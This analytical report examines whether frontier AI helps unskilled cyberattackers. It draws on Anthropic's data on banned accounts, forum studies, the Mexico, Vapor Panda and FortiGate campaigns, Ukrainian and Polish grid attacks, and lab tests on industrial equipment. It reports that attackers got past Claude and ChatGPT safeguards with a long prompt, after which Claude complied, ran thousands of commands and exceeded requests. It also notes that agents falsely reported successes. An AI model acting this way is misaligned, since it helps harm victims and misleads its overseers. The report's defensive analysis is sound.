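Irregular's *Frontier AI is empowering the least capable cyber actors* argues that the clearest gains go to the least skilled attackers, while the effect on elite hackers is less certain. The agent tests give a reason to agree. If an agent solves a network in every run without help, a beginner and an expert who use it will both succeed, but the beginner could have done far less than the expert without it.

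CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* argues instead that attackers in the middle of the skill range gain most. It says AI makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper to carry out, rather than changing what they look like. Some evidence on experienced testers fits this view, since those who intervened more often tended to get better results from the same agent.

That advantage should shrink as agents need less direction, which favours Irregular's position in the long run. For now, mid-level criminals also know how to choose victims, turn stolen access into money and obtain a model without its safeguards. Tests on practice networks don't measure these skills. A novice who can't obtain such a model may have to wait until an open-weight model matches the agents AISI tested.

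## Records of AI use in real cybercrime

Records of real attacks cover the parts of a crime that practice networks leave out. But criminals choose whether to use AI, so the records rarely show what the same people would have achieved without it.

### What attackers asked Claude to do

AI companies can see the requests that attackers make, which victims and police usually can't. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated checks and the company's investigators had found the accounts. The study excluded other accounts banned for hacking in that period because they lacked enough detail to classify.

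They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and recorded 482 different techniques in all. The table shows how many accounts used AI for four common purposes and one rare one.

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising code or files | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
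| Disabling or bypassing security software | 55% |
| Moving through a network after entry | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare for an attack. Far fewer used it to move through a network they had broken into, perhaps because AI was little help at that stage or because few of them reached it.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the user's intent and skill (up to 35 points), the model's ability to help and the way the user reached it (up to 35), and the actual or potential harm (up to 30). In the first six months, 33.5 percent of accounts scored as medium risk or higher. In the next six months, 56.1 percent did, though most of those were medium rather than high.

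The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. If each half of the year contained 416 accounts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase would run from about 16 to 29 percentage points. A change in which accounts Anthropic caught is a more plausible explanation, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also found that requests for help identifying user accounts on a network, which usually means the attacker is already inside, rose by 8.9 percent, while requests for help building attack tools fell by 12 percent.

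The analysis also reports that more people of low and middling skill were using models during live attacks in the second half of the year. This is its most important observation for the question about novices, but it gives no figure. An attacker who asks a model for help inside a network may not have achieved their goal, and might have managed without the help.

### Whether a wide range of techniques still shows skill

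Investigators have often judged an attacker's skill by the range of techniques in an attack. The median account in Anthropic's data used AI for 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues think might have suggested a mature, well-funded group five years earlier. If a model can supply the techniques, investigators can no longer infer what the person knows from their range.

That argument is reasonable, but the statistics don't test it directly. The number of techniques correlated at only 0.27 with the risk score, and technical skill correlated at 0.28 with the rest of the score, so each accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. Neither correlation compares the number of techniques with skill, so neither shows whether using a wide range of techniques still indicates skill. The measure of skill is also uncertain, because Claude graded it from each user's prompts and use of tools, and someone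 who copied an expert's prompt might have got an expert's grade.

The Chinese state group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100, although it used AI for only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues think the group stood out because it had built a system in which an agent could carry out successive stages of an attack. About four in five of the 832 accounts used Claude Code, so having an agent was not unusual. Building such a system took expertise in 2025, but people can now download software that does much of the same work, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

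Anthropic goes further in that later report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, and states that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. In one case, criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic thinks such attackers often don't understand the systems they are robbing and leave the details to the agent. This is the separation of ability from skill that Schneier describes.

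But the people in these cases already had relevant experience or training. ShinyHunters was known for large data thefts. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates studying computer engineering, and one of them had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw, and it worked on at least four websites. This person had also built custom software to search for exposed AI access keys.

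Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and novel, and says they are not typical. The cases show that a lone attacker with some technical background can now do work that used to take a team. This gain goes beyond saving time and resembles that of the mid-level penetration testers who broke into an internal network only when they had AI.

### What criminals tell one another

Criminals' own conversations give a less dramatic picture. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They used keywords to select 97,895 discussion threads that began between ChatGPT's release and December 2025. Software sorted these into topics, and two researchers read and classified about 3,200 threads. One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

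Researchers found little sign that AI was helping beginners overcome their lack of skill. Beginners already had access to ready-made scripts, which were more useful to them than programs they could get from a model only with effort. Even an AI that wrote equally good scripts would have added little.

People who could already program benefited more from chatbots. They used them to check errors and write routine code, often for ordinary jobs or hobby projects. Previously, they had searched the web or copied from reference sheets. Several argued that users need some programming knowledge to tell which part of the code has broken. Marcus Hutchins made a similar argument in 2023.

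Chatbots sold for crime disappointed most of their users. In 2024, people who said they had developed one of the best-known examples complained about the press coverage and admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot. Forum users then turned to bypassing the safeguards on mainstream models, but from late 2024 they reported that working methods were hard to find and usually failed within days. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards slow beginners down, even though a determined person can get past them.

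AI had its largest effects in businesses that already relied on automation and made little money from each victim or page view, such as manipulating search rankings, running fake social media accounts and romance scams. None of these requires breaking into a network.

The researchers later extended their data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. Since January, many forum users had adopted Claude for coding, as legitimate programmers had. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and people who discussed agents mostly used them for administrative chores.

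The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it misses state hackers, closed gangs and people who keep their methods to themselves. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had transformed hacking, somebody would be selling tools or guides for it on the forums. That is a good argument about specialised tools but a weaker one about agents. The researchers found that no market had developed for bots that browse online marketplaces because mainstream companies' agents could already do much of the work. A beginner with a capable agent may likewise have no need to buy anything from other criminals or ask them for help.

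Hughes and colleagues found that many newcomers join forums as much for company as for knowledge, so AI agents are unlikely to empty them. But someone who only wants to break into a system could now skip the forums.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's, because the banned accounts belong to people who used AI enough to attract attention, while the forums include many who tried it and gave up. The forum study is better evidence about ordinary low-level criminals, at least until the middle of 2026, than Anthropic's data, which are more useful for learning what committed criminals do with an agent.

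### The campaign against the Mexican government

From late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, an attacker used AI to break into at least nine Mexican public bodies. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up that investigated the campaign, reported the theft of 195 million records, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026). Mexico has about 130 million people, so many people must appear in more than one record. SC Media lists taxpayer records, civil registry files and voter lists among the stolen data, and Monterrey's water utility among the victims.

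Accounts differ on how many people carried out the campaign. Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental* (2026) cites Gambit's finding that one person carried out all of it. Dark Reading's *Cyberattack on Mexico's Government Agencies Highlight AI Threat* and Maschmeyer both describe a small group of hacktivists. The number of attackers affects how much work AI seems to have replaced, since attacking nine agencies in about seven weeks is harder for one person than for five.

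AI did a large part of the work in a hack of Mexican government networks. Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reports that Claude at first warned the attacker about malicious intent but then complied and ran thousands of commands on the networks. According to Dark Reading, the attackers took 40 minutes to get past the safeguards on Claude and ChatGPT. The models then looked for flaws and built tools, often doing more than the attackers had asked.

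The evidence on the attacker's skill is mixed. Gambit found that the attacker combined manual techniques with AI, so at least part of the operation relied on human know-how. The instructions that defeated the safeguards ran to about 1,000 lines, which a novice would probably have struggled to write but could have copied. The attacker also left the chat transcripts unsecured, which is how Gambit discovered the campaign. This was careless, but a skilled attacker could also have done it, and a state group made a similar mistake later in the year.

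Dark Reading concludes that commercial AI dramatically lowers the skill attackers need. The case fits that conclusion but cannot prove it, because there is nothing to compare it with. The agencies together also had at least 20 exploitable flaws, so they may not have been hard targets.

The size of the breach is also in dispute. SC Media reports that the tax authority and the electoral institute both dismissed it. Public bodies have a reason to deny breaches, but transcripts can be unreliable too, because agents sometimes report successes that never happened, as they did in the Chinese campaign of 2025. Copies of the stolen files are better evidence, and Gambit recovered material from servers the attacker controlled.

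### Vapor Panda's 200 targets

Vapor Panda, a Chinese state-backed espionage group named by the security company CrowdStrike, used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in the 11 days from 17 October 2026. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence firms, according to *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026).

The group is almost certainly skilled. CrowdStrike first identified it in February 2021, long before AI agents were available, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). CrowdStrike had not seen it use AI before this campaign.

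The agents ran mostly on a model from DeepSeek. One main agent divided the work among others, which planned and carried out individual tasks and shared what they learned. When one approach failed, they tried another. A human operator chose the targets and stepped in at important decisions, writing instructions in Chinese. For the attack on a Greek government body, the operator also gave the agent access keys from a 2022 copy of the organisation's mail directory and another key from what the operator described as a 2024 leak. A novice with the same agents would not have had such a collection of keys.

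*China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers. Meyers said that people typing commands by hand had usually managed up to 40 an hour, while the agents could exceed 1,500. This increase of more than 37 times does not necessarily mean the group accomplished that much more, because an agent may issue dozens of commands to learn what an expert would learn from one. In a single intrusion, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens of input, which suggests much trial and error.

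The attacks' success rate is less certain. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine organisations, or fewer than 5 percent of the targets. But the company told Kapko that about 70 percent of the targets, or roughly 140, had either a confirmed break-in or evidence of one that gave it "moderate confidence". Headlines used the larger figure. The Chinese operation of 2025 got into only a few of about 30 targets. This campaign's success rate was much higher than that if most of the suspected break-ins were real, but may have been lower if only the nine confirmed ones were.

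Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor early press coverage cited confirmation from a government or a victim. The attackers' main failure was in securing their control server, which intermittently exposed their tools, target files and transcripts. CrowdStrike collected the transcripts.

Meyers told Kapko that only the speed and scale of the attacks were new. CrowdStrike likewise thinks the agents let a small team pursue more targets without changing its basic mission. This is some of the strongest real-world evidence that AI makes skilled attackers more efficient, because the same group was active before it had agents and its list of targets grew after it started using them. A count of the group's targets in a typical two-week period before it had agents would make the comparison much firmer.

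A smaller campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America shows how people and agents can divide the work. According to Zorz, the security company Kaspersky found that Chinese-speaking attackers had broken in by hand, explored for about a day and then done nothing for two weeks. After they installed an agent, it took three to four days to gain control of the network's most powerful accounts. The case is weaker evidence of how much time an agent saves, because human attackers sometimes do this in days too.

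### The FortiGate firewalls

In early 2026, Amazon's security analysts reported that a Russian-speaking attacker had used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries, according to Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet.

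The total is poor evidence of skill, though it does show wide reach. All the devices belonged to one product line, so an attacker who found a method that worked on one could have repeated it on others. They were spread across 55 countries, about 11 per country, so it seems more likely that the attacker looked for any firewall they could get into than that they chose particular victims. The total also leaves out failed attempts, so an expert who got into 600 of 1,000 firewalls would have the same total as a beginner who got into 600 of 100,000.

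Taking control of a firewall is also an early stage in an attack. It may give an intruder a way into the network behind it, but the work there is harder to repeat automatically because every organisation's systems are different. Breaking into 600 firewalls is therefore a much smaller achievement than completing 600 attacks.

A campaign like this could still be relevant to the common claim that AI hasn't enabled novices to attack critical infrastructure, because small utilities use firewalls too. But the attacker would have to get from the firewall to the utility's systems and carry out an attack there.

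### Whether attacks have become more common

If AI lets criminals reach more victims, the number of attacks should eventually rise faster than before. Orange Cyberdefense, part of the French telecoms group Orange, counts cyber extortion incidents, in which hackers steal data to sell or hold to ransom. *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026), published in the Financial Times, reports the company's totals.

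| Period | Extortion incidents |
|---|---|
| 2020 | About 1,500 |
| 2025 | 7,100 |
| January to September 2026 | 7,500 |

These figures don't clearly show an effect of AI, because extortion grew in 2026 at roughly its average rate over the previous five years, even though agents became far more capable. The count was already rising before ChatGPT existed, and from 2020 to 2025 it rose by an average of about 36 percent a year. Another year at that rate would bring it to about 9,700 in 2026. There were more incidents in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025, and that pace points to about 10,000 for the full year, only 3 percent more than the earlier growth rate would produce.

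This doesn't prove that AI had no effect. Growth in individual years may have differed widely from the average, and AI could have contributed to it after 2022. In 2026, AI might also have made up for the weakening of some other cause of growth. But anyone who credits AI with the whole increase has to explain why the earlier growth happened without it. Wilson's article lists several causes other than AI: more of the economy had moved online, cybercrime had become more professional, and cryptocurrencies had made it easier for hackers to get paid.

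The number of extortion groups rose from 33 in 2020 to 114 in 2025. The average group was responsible for about 45 incidents in 2020 and 62 in 2025, so most of the growth in incidents came from additional groups rather than busier ones. If AI mainly made existing criminals more productive, one might expect more of the growth to come from busier groups. But the new groups are not necessarily made up of novices, since experienced criminals leave one gang to start another, and some rename their gang to avoid the police. Hughes and colleagues also describe how criminals have rented out tools and services since long before AI, which lets people enter the business with less skill.

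Wilson reports that Orange found no extortion attack in 2026 that AI had run automatically, though some attackers may have used AI tools. Charl van der Walt, who leads Orange's security research, thinks AI is exposing existing security problems rather than causing them. Hutchins, whom Wilson also interviewed, said hackers were mostly using AI to trick people into giving up their passwords. Hackers have little reason to spend time and money on new software flaws when tricking people works.

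Orange's finding seems to conflict with Anthropic's account of extortionists whose AI agents did nearly all the work. Part of the difference may come from definitions, because people still chose the targets and made the demands in Anthropic's cases. The two companies may also have different evidence, since Anthropic could read the attackers' prompts, while an outside investigator may see only the damage and the ransom demand.

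CrowdStrike's count of attacks that use agents has risen much faster, from about 45 in September 2026 to 126 in October with a day still to go, according to Kapko. Such attacks are probably becoming more common, but two months are too few to establish a trend, and analysts find more of these attacks once they learn to recognize them. The total number of attacks also may not be rising, because some criminals may simply have switched to agents for attacks they would have carried out anyway.

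### Who is missing from the records

Each of these records is more likely to include some kinds of attacker than others. Anthropic can ban only people it catches misusing its models, and it cannot see anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine. Attackers with stolen access keys are also harder to identify, because their requests appear to come from the keys' owners. The French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month using only stolen keys.

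Investigators who examine a victim's network may find no AI there, even if the intrusion was unusually fast. In the campaign that Kaspersky studied, the model ran on the attackers' own server, and the program on the victim's computers only carried out the commands it received. Counts based on damage to victims may therefore understate how widely attackers use AI.

The most detailed cases come from attackers who made mistakes. Gambit and CrowdStrike learned from exposed transcripts what attackers had asked their AI agents to do. More careful attackers may use AI differently, perhaps with closer supervision or on fewer targets.

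Companies also choose which cases to publish. CrowdStrike and Gambit sell security, so alarming discoveries are good for business. Hughes and colleagues warn that security firms have reasons to present a few experiments as a major trend. A report of misuse can damage Anthropic's reputation, but it can also advertise how powerful its models are and how well it polices them. Published cases are therefore a poor guide to how common such attacks are, though this doesn't mean that the reported attacks didn't happen. A company's judgement that an attacker was unskilled deserves more scrutiny than its evidence that an attack took place.

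Novices are especially easy to miss. If a beginner tried to attack a utility with an open-weight model and failed, the attempt would probably appear in none of these records. If the beginner succeeded, investigators would see a break-in much like any other and might attribute it to someone more experienced. They might realise that a novice had relied on AI only after an arrest, if files on a seized computer showed what the attacker could do before using it.

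## What past attacks on power grids required

The best-documented power cuts caused by hackers happened in Ukraine in 2015, 2016 and 2022. A fourth attack, on Polish energy sites in December 2025, damaged equipment but caused no power cuts. All three Ukrainian attacks came before the release of ChatGPT, so they show what attackers had to do themselves. For a novice to cause a blackout, AI would have to do that work or make it unnecessary.

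| | Ukraine, December 2015 | Ukraine, December 2016 | Ukraine, October 2022 | Poland, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence group | Electrum, closely linked to Sandworm | Sandworm | A Russian-linked group, though investigators disagree about which |
| Time inside before the attack | 6 to 19 months | 2 to 11 months | 4 months or more | 11 days at one heating plant, perhaps 9 months at another |
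| Industrial expertise | Operating three different control systems and disabling substation equipment | Writing malware for grid equipment | Misusing the utility's own control software | Disabling several kinds of industrial controller |
| Who lost power | About 225,000 customers | Parts of Kyiv and the surrounding region | Number unclear | Nobody |
| Length of outage | Up to 6 hours | Just over 1 hour | Less than a day | None |
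| Recovery | Engineers worked the substations by hand | Staff switched to manual operation | Unclear | Staff reset the controllers and loaded backups |

### Three companies at once

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect parts of a grid, at more than 50 substations belonging to three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the groundwork probably began with deceptive emails in May 2014, 19 months earlier. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training organisation SANS and E-ISAC, the body through which North American power companies share warnings, starts the timeline in March 2015, nine months before the attack. Its analysts could not tell whether the intruders already planned a blackout when they first got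 in. These periods therefore show how long the attackers had, which may be more than they needed.

The attackers entered through the companies' office networks, stole login details and used them to reach the systems that control the grid. At one company, operators watched their cursors move by themselves and open the breakers. SANS and E-ISAC found no sign that the attackers had exploited a software flaw. The attackers caused the outage by giving the control systems ordinary commands. Their malware helped them get in and delayed the repairs, but it could not have caused the outage.

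The attackers had to know three different control systems, one for each company. They also damaged devices that carry commands to the substations, so that the companies could not close the breakers again remotely. SANS and E-ISAC have high confidence that the attackers had tested this on their own equipment. At one company they flooded the call centre with thousands of calls, and in at least one they arranged for the backup power supply to fail. Lee and Conway, in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, put the effort at 20 people working for 45 minutes. Both men helped to investigate the attack and write the 2016 analysis, which concluded that the attackers' greatest strength was their ability to study the companies for months and then act at several sites together, rather than their tools or technical expertise.

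Power returned within six hours because engineers travelled to the substations and worked the breakers by hand. More than two months later, the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely. Lee and Conway report that the companies went without automation for almost a year.

SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outages were short and affected few of the country's customers. The extreme scenario that GovAI examined would be thousands of times more disruptive.

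### Expertise turned into software

A year later, attackers cut the power at a single transmission substation outside Kyiv, this time using Industroyer (also called CRASHOVERRIDE), the first known malware designed to attack a power grid. *Anatomy of an attack* (Slowik, 2018) reconstructs the operation from logs and other records, and finds that most of the intrusion relied on standard methods that even a junior penetration tester would recognise. The malware itself was unusual. It had separate modules for different kinds of grid equipment, and it worked only if the attackers chose the right module and installed it on a computer that could communicate with the equipment.

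According to Lee and Conway, the malware did in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes in 2015. They argue that the attackers could have used it on every transmission substation in the world that had the same equipment. This supports Schneier's argument that software lets people do things they lack the skill to do themselves, and the malware was used years before AI agents existed.

But the 45 seconds cover only the final stage of the attack. Slowik dates the first intrusion to between January and October 2016, and the attackers spent part of December exploring the control network. Specialists also had to write the malware. Slowik thinks these specialists may previously have been Sandworm's own team for developing industrial attacks.

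The 2016 attack also had a smaller effect than the 2015 attack. The outage lasted just over an hour, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). Slowik (2018) adds in slides on the case that the utility switched to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes.

The attackers also tried to disable protective relays, devices that disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. Dragos, the industrial security company that Lee runs, thinks they were probably aiming for physical destruction, with the blackout only a first step. The team had state backing, specialised malware and months of access, and it managed to switch off a substation, but its attempt to disable the relays failed.

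In 2022 the hacking group Sandworm attacked a Ukrainian power utility using the utility's own control software instead of writing elaborate malware. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023), who investigated the attack for the security company Mandiant, think these simpler tools probably reduced the time and resources it took. They report in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* that the group had been in the network since at least June, and may have developed the industrial part of the attack in as little as two months.

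Sandworm may have been ready to attack three weeks before 10 October, when it cut the power just as Russia began several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure. Proska and colleagues suspect that the group waited for the strikes, but they lack the evidence to link them to the outage. SC Magazine's *Ukraine's power grid targeted by Sandworm hackers last year* reports that the outage lasted less than a day. Sandworm's methods still left room for error. Two days after the outage began, it wiped files on the utility's office computers but not on the control system, possibly because different teams had failed to coordinate.

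Preparation therefore seems to have become quicker between 2015 and 2022 without help from language models. If the next grid attack takes only a few weeks to prepare, that alone won't show that AI made the difference. The trend is also uncertain, because it rests on three successful attacks and whatever traces the intruders left. Quicker methods don't guarantee success either. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) describes a failed attempt in April 2022 to cause a blackout through a regional Ukrainian energy company with a new version of Industroyer.

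### Poland, where access was easy and a blackout was not

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes most of these attacks in detail in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

Getting into the wind and solar farms seems to have taken little skill. Their remote access systems didn't require multi-factor authentication, and many devices inside still had their default passwords. The attackers damaged the controllers that connect the farms to the grid operators, and had automated at least part of this work. The operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating power. CERT Polska concluded that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

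The larger of the two plants heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. Intruders had been stealing data and login details there since March. In December, attackers tried to destroy the plant's data, but security software blocked them. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people were responsible for both.

At the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, the attackers did interfere with a physical process. They reached the plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that the two sites shared. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they studied the plant's network for about a week, then shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats its water. They also tried to reach some of the motor controls but failed, most likely because their reconnaissance was incomplete. Staff started recovery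 while the attackers were still in the network, resetting the controllers and reloading the programs from backups. No customer lost heat or electricity.

This attack looks the most achievable of the group for someone with less skill. The controller that gave the attackers a way into the plant still had its default password, and they were in the plant's network for only 11 days. But they already controlled a wind farm, where they got into a router even though the installer had changed its default password. They also found a route that CERT Polska had never seen in a real attack, and they could operate several models of controller. The attack caused only a short stoppage at one plant.

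AI probably played a small part in the campaign. CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote most of one script that the attackers used to destroy files at the manufacturer. The script ran on ordinary computers and played no part in controlling machinery, and the attackers already had other programs that did the same job, so AI seems to have made them more efficient.

The attackers were almost certainly not novices. CERT Polska found that their servers and hijacked routers overlapped with those of Static Tundra, a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Dragos and the security company ESET attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a different group, Sandworm. CERT Polska saw some similarities to Sandworm's past work but considered them too general to establish who was responsible.

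### Why a break-in is not a blackout

SANS and E-ISAC divide an attack on industrial equipment into two stages. The first is the intrusion, which ends with the attacker inside the control network. In the second, the attacker develops, tests and uses a way to affect the equipment. Most of the experiments and practice networks in earlier sections correspond to the first stage.

The second stage is difficult partly because every site is different. Power companies buy equipment from different suppliers, connect it in their own ways and often keep it for decades. European and North American grids also tend to use different protocols for sending commands to equipment, so malware written for one may need new modules for the other.

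The attacker also has to understand the physical process. Opening a breaker cuts off a neighbourhood only if electricity can't reach it by another path. To choose the right breakers, the attacker has to know how the network is arranged and how much power is flowing through it that day.

Protective relays and similar safety devices react to dangerous conditions automatically, which can turn an attempt to wreck a transformer into a brief outage. Grid operators also keep spare capacity in case power stations fail, which limits the damage further. The Polish grid could have withstood the loss of 30 wind and solar farms, and the reported shutdown of a British power plant in 2026 did not affect the country's wider supply. If staff can run the equipment by hand, they can soon restore power unless the attacker stops them.

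These obstacles are weaker than they used to be. Lee and Conway think differences between sites made infrastructure defensible for decades, and that companies are now giving up this protection by standardising their equipment, for good operational reasons. They point to Pipedream, a set of tools that can disrupt equipment in many industries, which Dragos and US agencies discovered before anyone had used it to cause damage. Lee's company sells protection against such tools, so his account of the danger should be read with some caution, but the logic is sound, because attackers who have to learn only one system can reuse that knowledge wherever they find it.

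### What AI could replace

Much of the general knowledge an attack requires is available in writing. Manuals explain how a controller works, and textbooks explain how a grid balances supply and demand. Before the 2015 attack, suppliers had posted online which types of equipment the Ukrainian companies used. A language model can find such material, translate it and explain it to a beginner. It can also write programs that apply this knowledge, though they may not work on real industrial equipment.

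Knowledge of a particular site is harder to get because most of it isn't public. To learn which breaker serves which district, an attacker needs access to the company's own diagrams and screens. A chatbot can't provide that access, but an agent might, since agents have taken over whole practice networks. Once inside, an agent could read the company's files far faster than a person could.

To rehearse an attack, hackers need a system to practise on. The most famous example is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The New York Times reported in January 2011 that Israel had tested it on centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's. Written information could not have replaced those machines, though an accurate simulation might replace some of them.

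An attacker can skip rehearsal and accept a greater risk of failure. That is a bad choice for a state that wants to black out a particular city on a particular day, but it makes more sense for someone who would be satisfied with any effect at any site, as a novice is more likely to be.

Coordination was the attackers' main strength in 2015, and AI may now be able to do more of that work, as it did in the Vapor Panda campaign. But the 2015 attackers struck three power companies within half an hour of each other, which is a different kind of task because an early mistake at one company can alert the other two. Nobody has shown that AI agents can do this against real defenders.

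Even if AI perfectly explained spare capacity and manual operation to a novice, the grid would still have power to spare and engineers could still drive to a substation to operate it by hand. To overcome both, an attacker would have to hit many sites or prevent repairs for a long time, so AI's help with knowledge matters more for a local disruption than for a wide or lasting blackout.

### What unskilled attackers have done without AI

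The grid attacks are a poor guide to the skill needed to attack the easiest targets. Small water systems and similar sites often have none of the obstacles that the attackers faced in Ukraine, and people with little skill have already tampered with some of these sites.

In January 2024 a group calling itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn claimed responsibility for making water tanks overflow in two small Texas towns, Muleshoe and Abernathy. When the US Treasury sanctioned two of the group's members that July, it said the towns had lost tens of thousands of gallons of water, but that the group's lack of technical sophistication had so far prevented major damage. In April 2025 someone opened a valve at a dam in western Norway, releasing roughly 500 litres a second for about four hours. Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers. Nobody was hurt in either case.

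These local disruptions suggest that attacks on infrastructure don't always take expertise. But they don't show that AI has enabled novices to carry out such attacks, since the attackers seem to have succeeded without it. If anything, they make AI's contribution harder to prove, because a beginner who used an AI agent to open the same valve might have been able to do it without one.

These attacks also show that a novice might need only a little help from AI. Many people would not know how to find a water pump exposed to the internet or what to do with its controls, and a chatbot could help with both. Lee and Conway describe small electricity cooperatives, water utilities and gas pipelines that lack basic security. Thousands of American utilities share contractors even for ordinary computer support, and many cannot spend money on security without a regulator's approval.

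Not every utility can count on manual operation. Lee and Conway say that Ukraine recovered quickly largely because its operators still knew how to run the grid by hand, and that the recovery is often mistaken for a success of its defences. A company that has cut its field staff, or whose younger employees have only ever used the automated system, might take much longer to recover. Running by hand is also tiring and expensive, so a utility that can manage for a day may struggle for a month. Some failures also attract attention even when they are brief. An hour without water pressure can lead to advice to boil water, which frightens people far more than an hour without a wind farm's data.

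Some attacks may go unrecognised. At the smaller Polish plant, staff first assumed that maintenance engineers had stopped the turbine by mistake. CERT Polska investigated only because it knew of similar events that day. Lee and Conway say that some companies can't tell whether hackers caused a failure, because they weren't recording traffic on their control networks. A novice's clumsy attack on a small site, with or without AI, could be mistaken for an equipment fault.

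### Who attacks infrastructure now

States are behind most of the known attacks. The RUSI article on the threat to Britain links about 75 percent of recent cyberattacks on UK infrastructure to hostile states. In 2018, Dragos tracked five groups that targeted industrial systems, and it now tracks more than twenty. Lee and Conway attribute the rise partly to better detection and partly to more attackers deciding that such targets are worth the investment.

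The British figure is consistent with novices not being the main threat, but it can't show whether AI has enabled any of them. The other 25 percent could include criminals, activists, and unidentified attackers. The figure also covers attacks in general, so an attack on a power company's email counts as much as one on its turbines.

A link to a state doesn't prove that a group is skilled. In December 2025, US prosecutors alleged that Russian military intelligence had founded and funded the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, which the Treasury had described as technically unsophisticated. Sandworm, the team that blacked out parts of Ukraine, also belongs to Russian military intelligence. A count of state-linked attacks could therefore include both Sandworm's blackouts and the Cyber Army's attack that made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe.

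## Laboratory tests of AI against industrial equipment

The attackers who cut the power in Ukraine still had to control industrial equipment after they broke in. Most tests of AI leave out that stage, but four organisations covered some of it in 2026. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm and defence contractor, had AI models attack a laboratory version of a factory. The security company Frenos asked models to plan attacks on industrial systems. Forescout, another security company, used Claude to help attack a single controller, and AISI ran models on a simulated industrial plant. None of these tests included novices.

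| | Booz Allen | Frenos | Forescout | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Acted | Planned | Acted | Acted |
| Equipment | Real, in a laboratory | None | One real controller | Simulated |
| Defences | Firewalls and detection software | None | None | None |
| Human help | Network boundaries, approval of physical actions | Information about targets | Constant guidance from a researcher | Access to the network at the start |
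| Furthest result | Control of equipment, including a robot arm that moved | A written plan | Control of the controller, then its accidental destruction | A completed attack on the simulated plant |

### Plans that nobody carried out

Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, as Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*. In 2,520 of these tests, a model received information about possible targets and had to construct a complete attack plan to achieve a given objective.

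| Models | Attempts that produced a complete plan |
|---|---|
| The three most successful | About 90% each |
| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The best foreign open-weight model scored higher than three of the frontier models, but its lead over the strongest of those three could be due to chance. If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model had 252, and the 95 percent confidence interval for that lead would run from about minus 4 to plus 13 percentage points.

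A success rate of 36 percent may be more useful to an expert than to a beginner. If the attempts were independent, asking that model for three plans would give about a 74 percent chance of getting at least one good plan. An expert could probably identify the good plan, but a beginner might not be able to.

Writing a plan is weaker evidence of a model's ability than operating the equipment, because some mistakes appear only when someone tries the plan. In Booz Allen's laboratory, one controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. Neither problem would have appeared if the model had only written a plan, and a grader might still have accepted that plan as complete.

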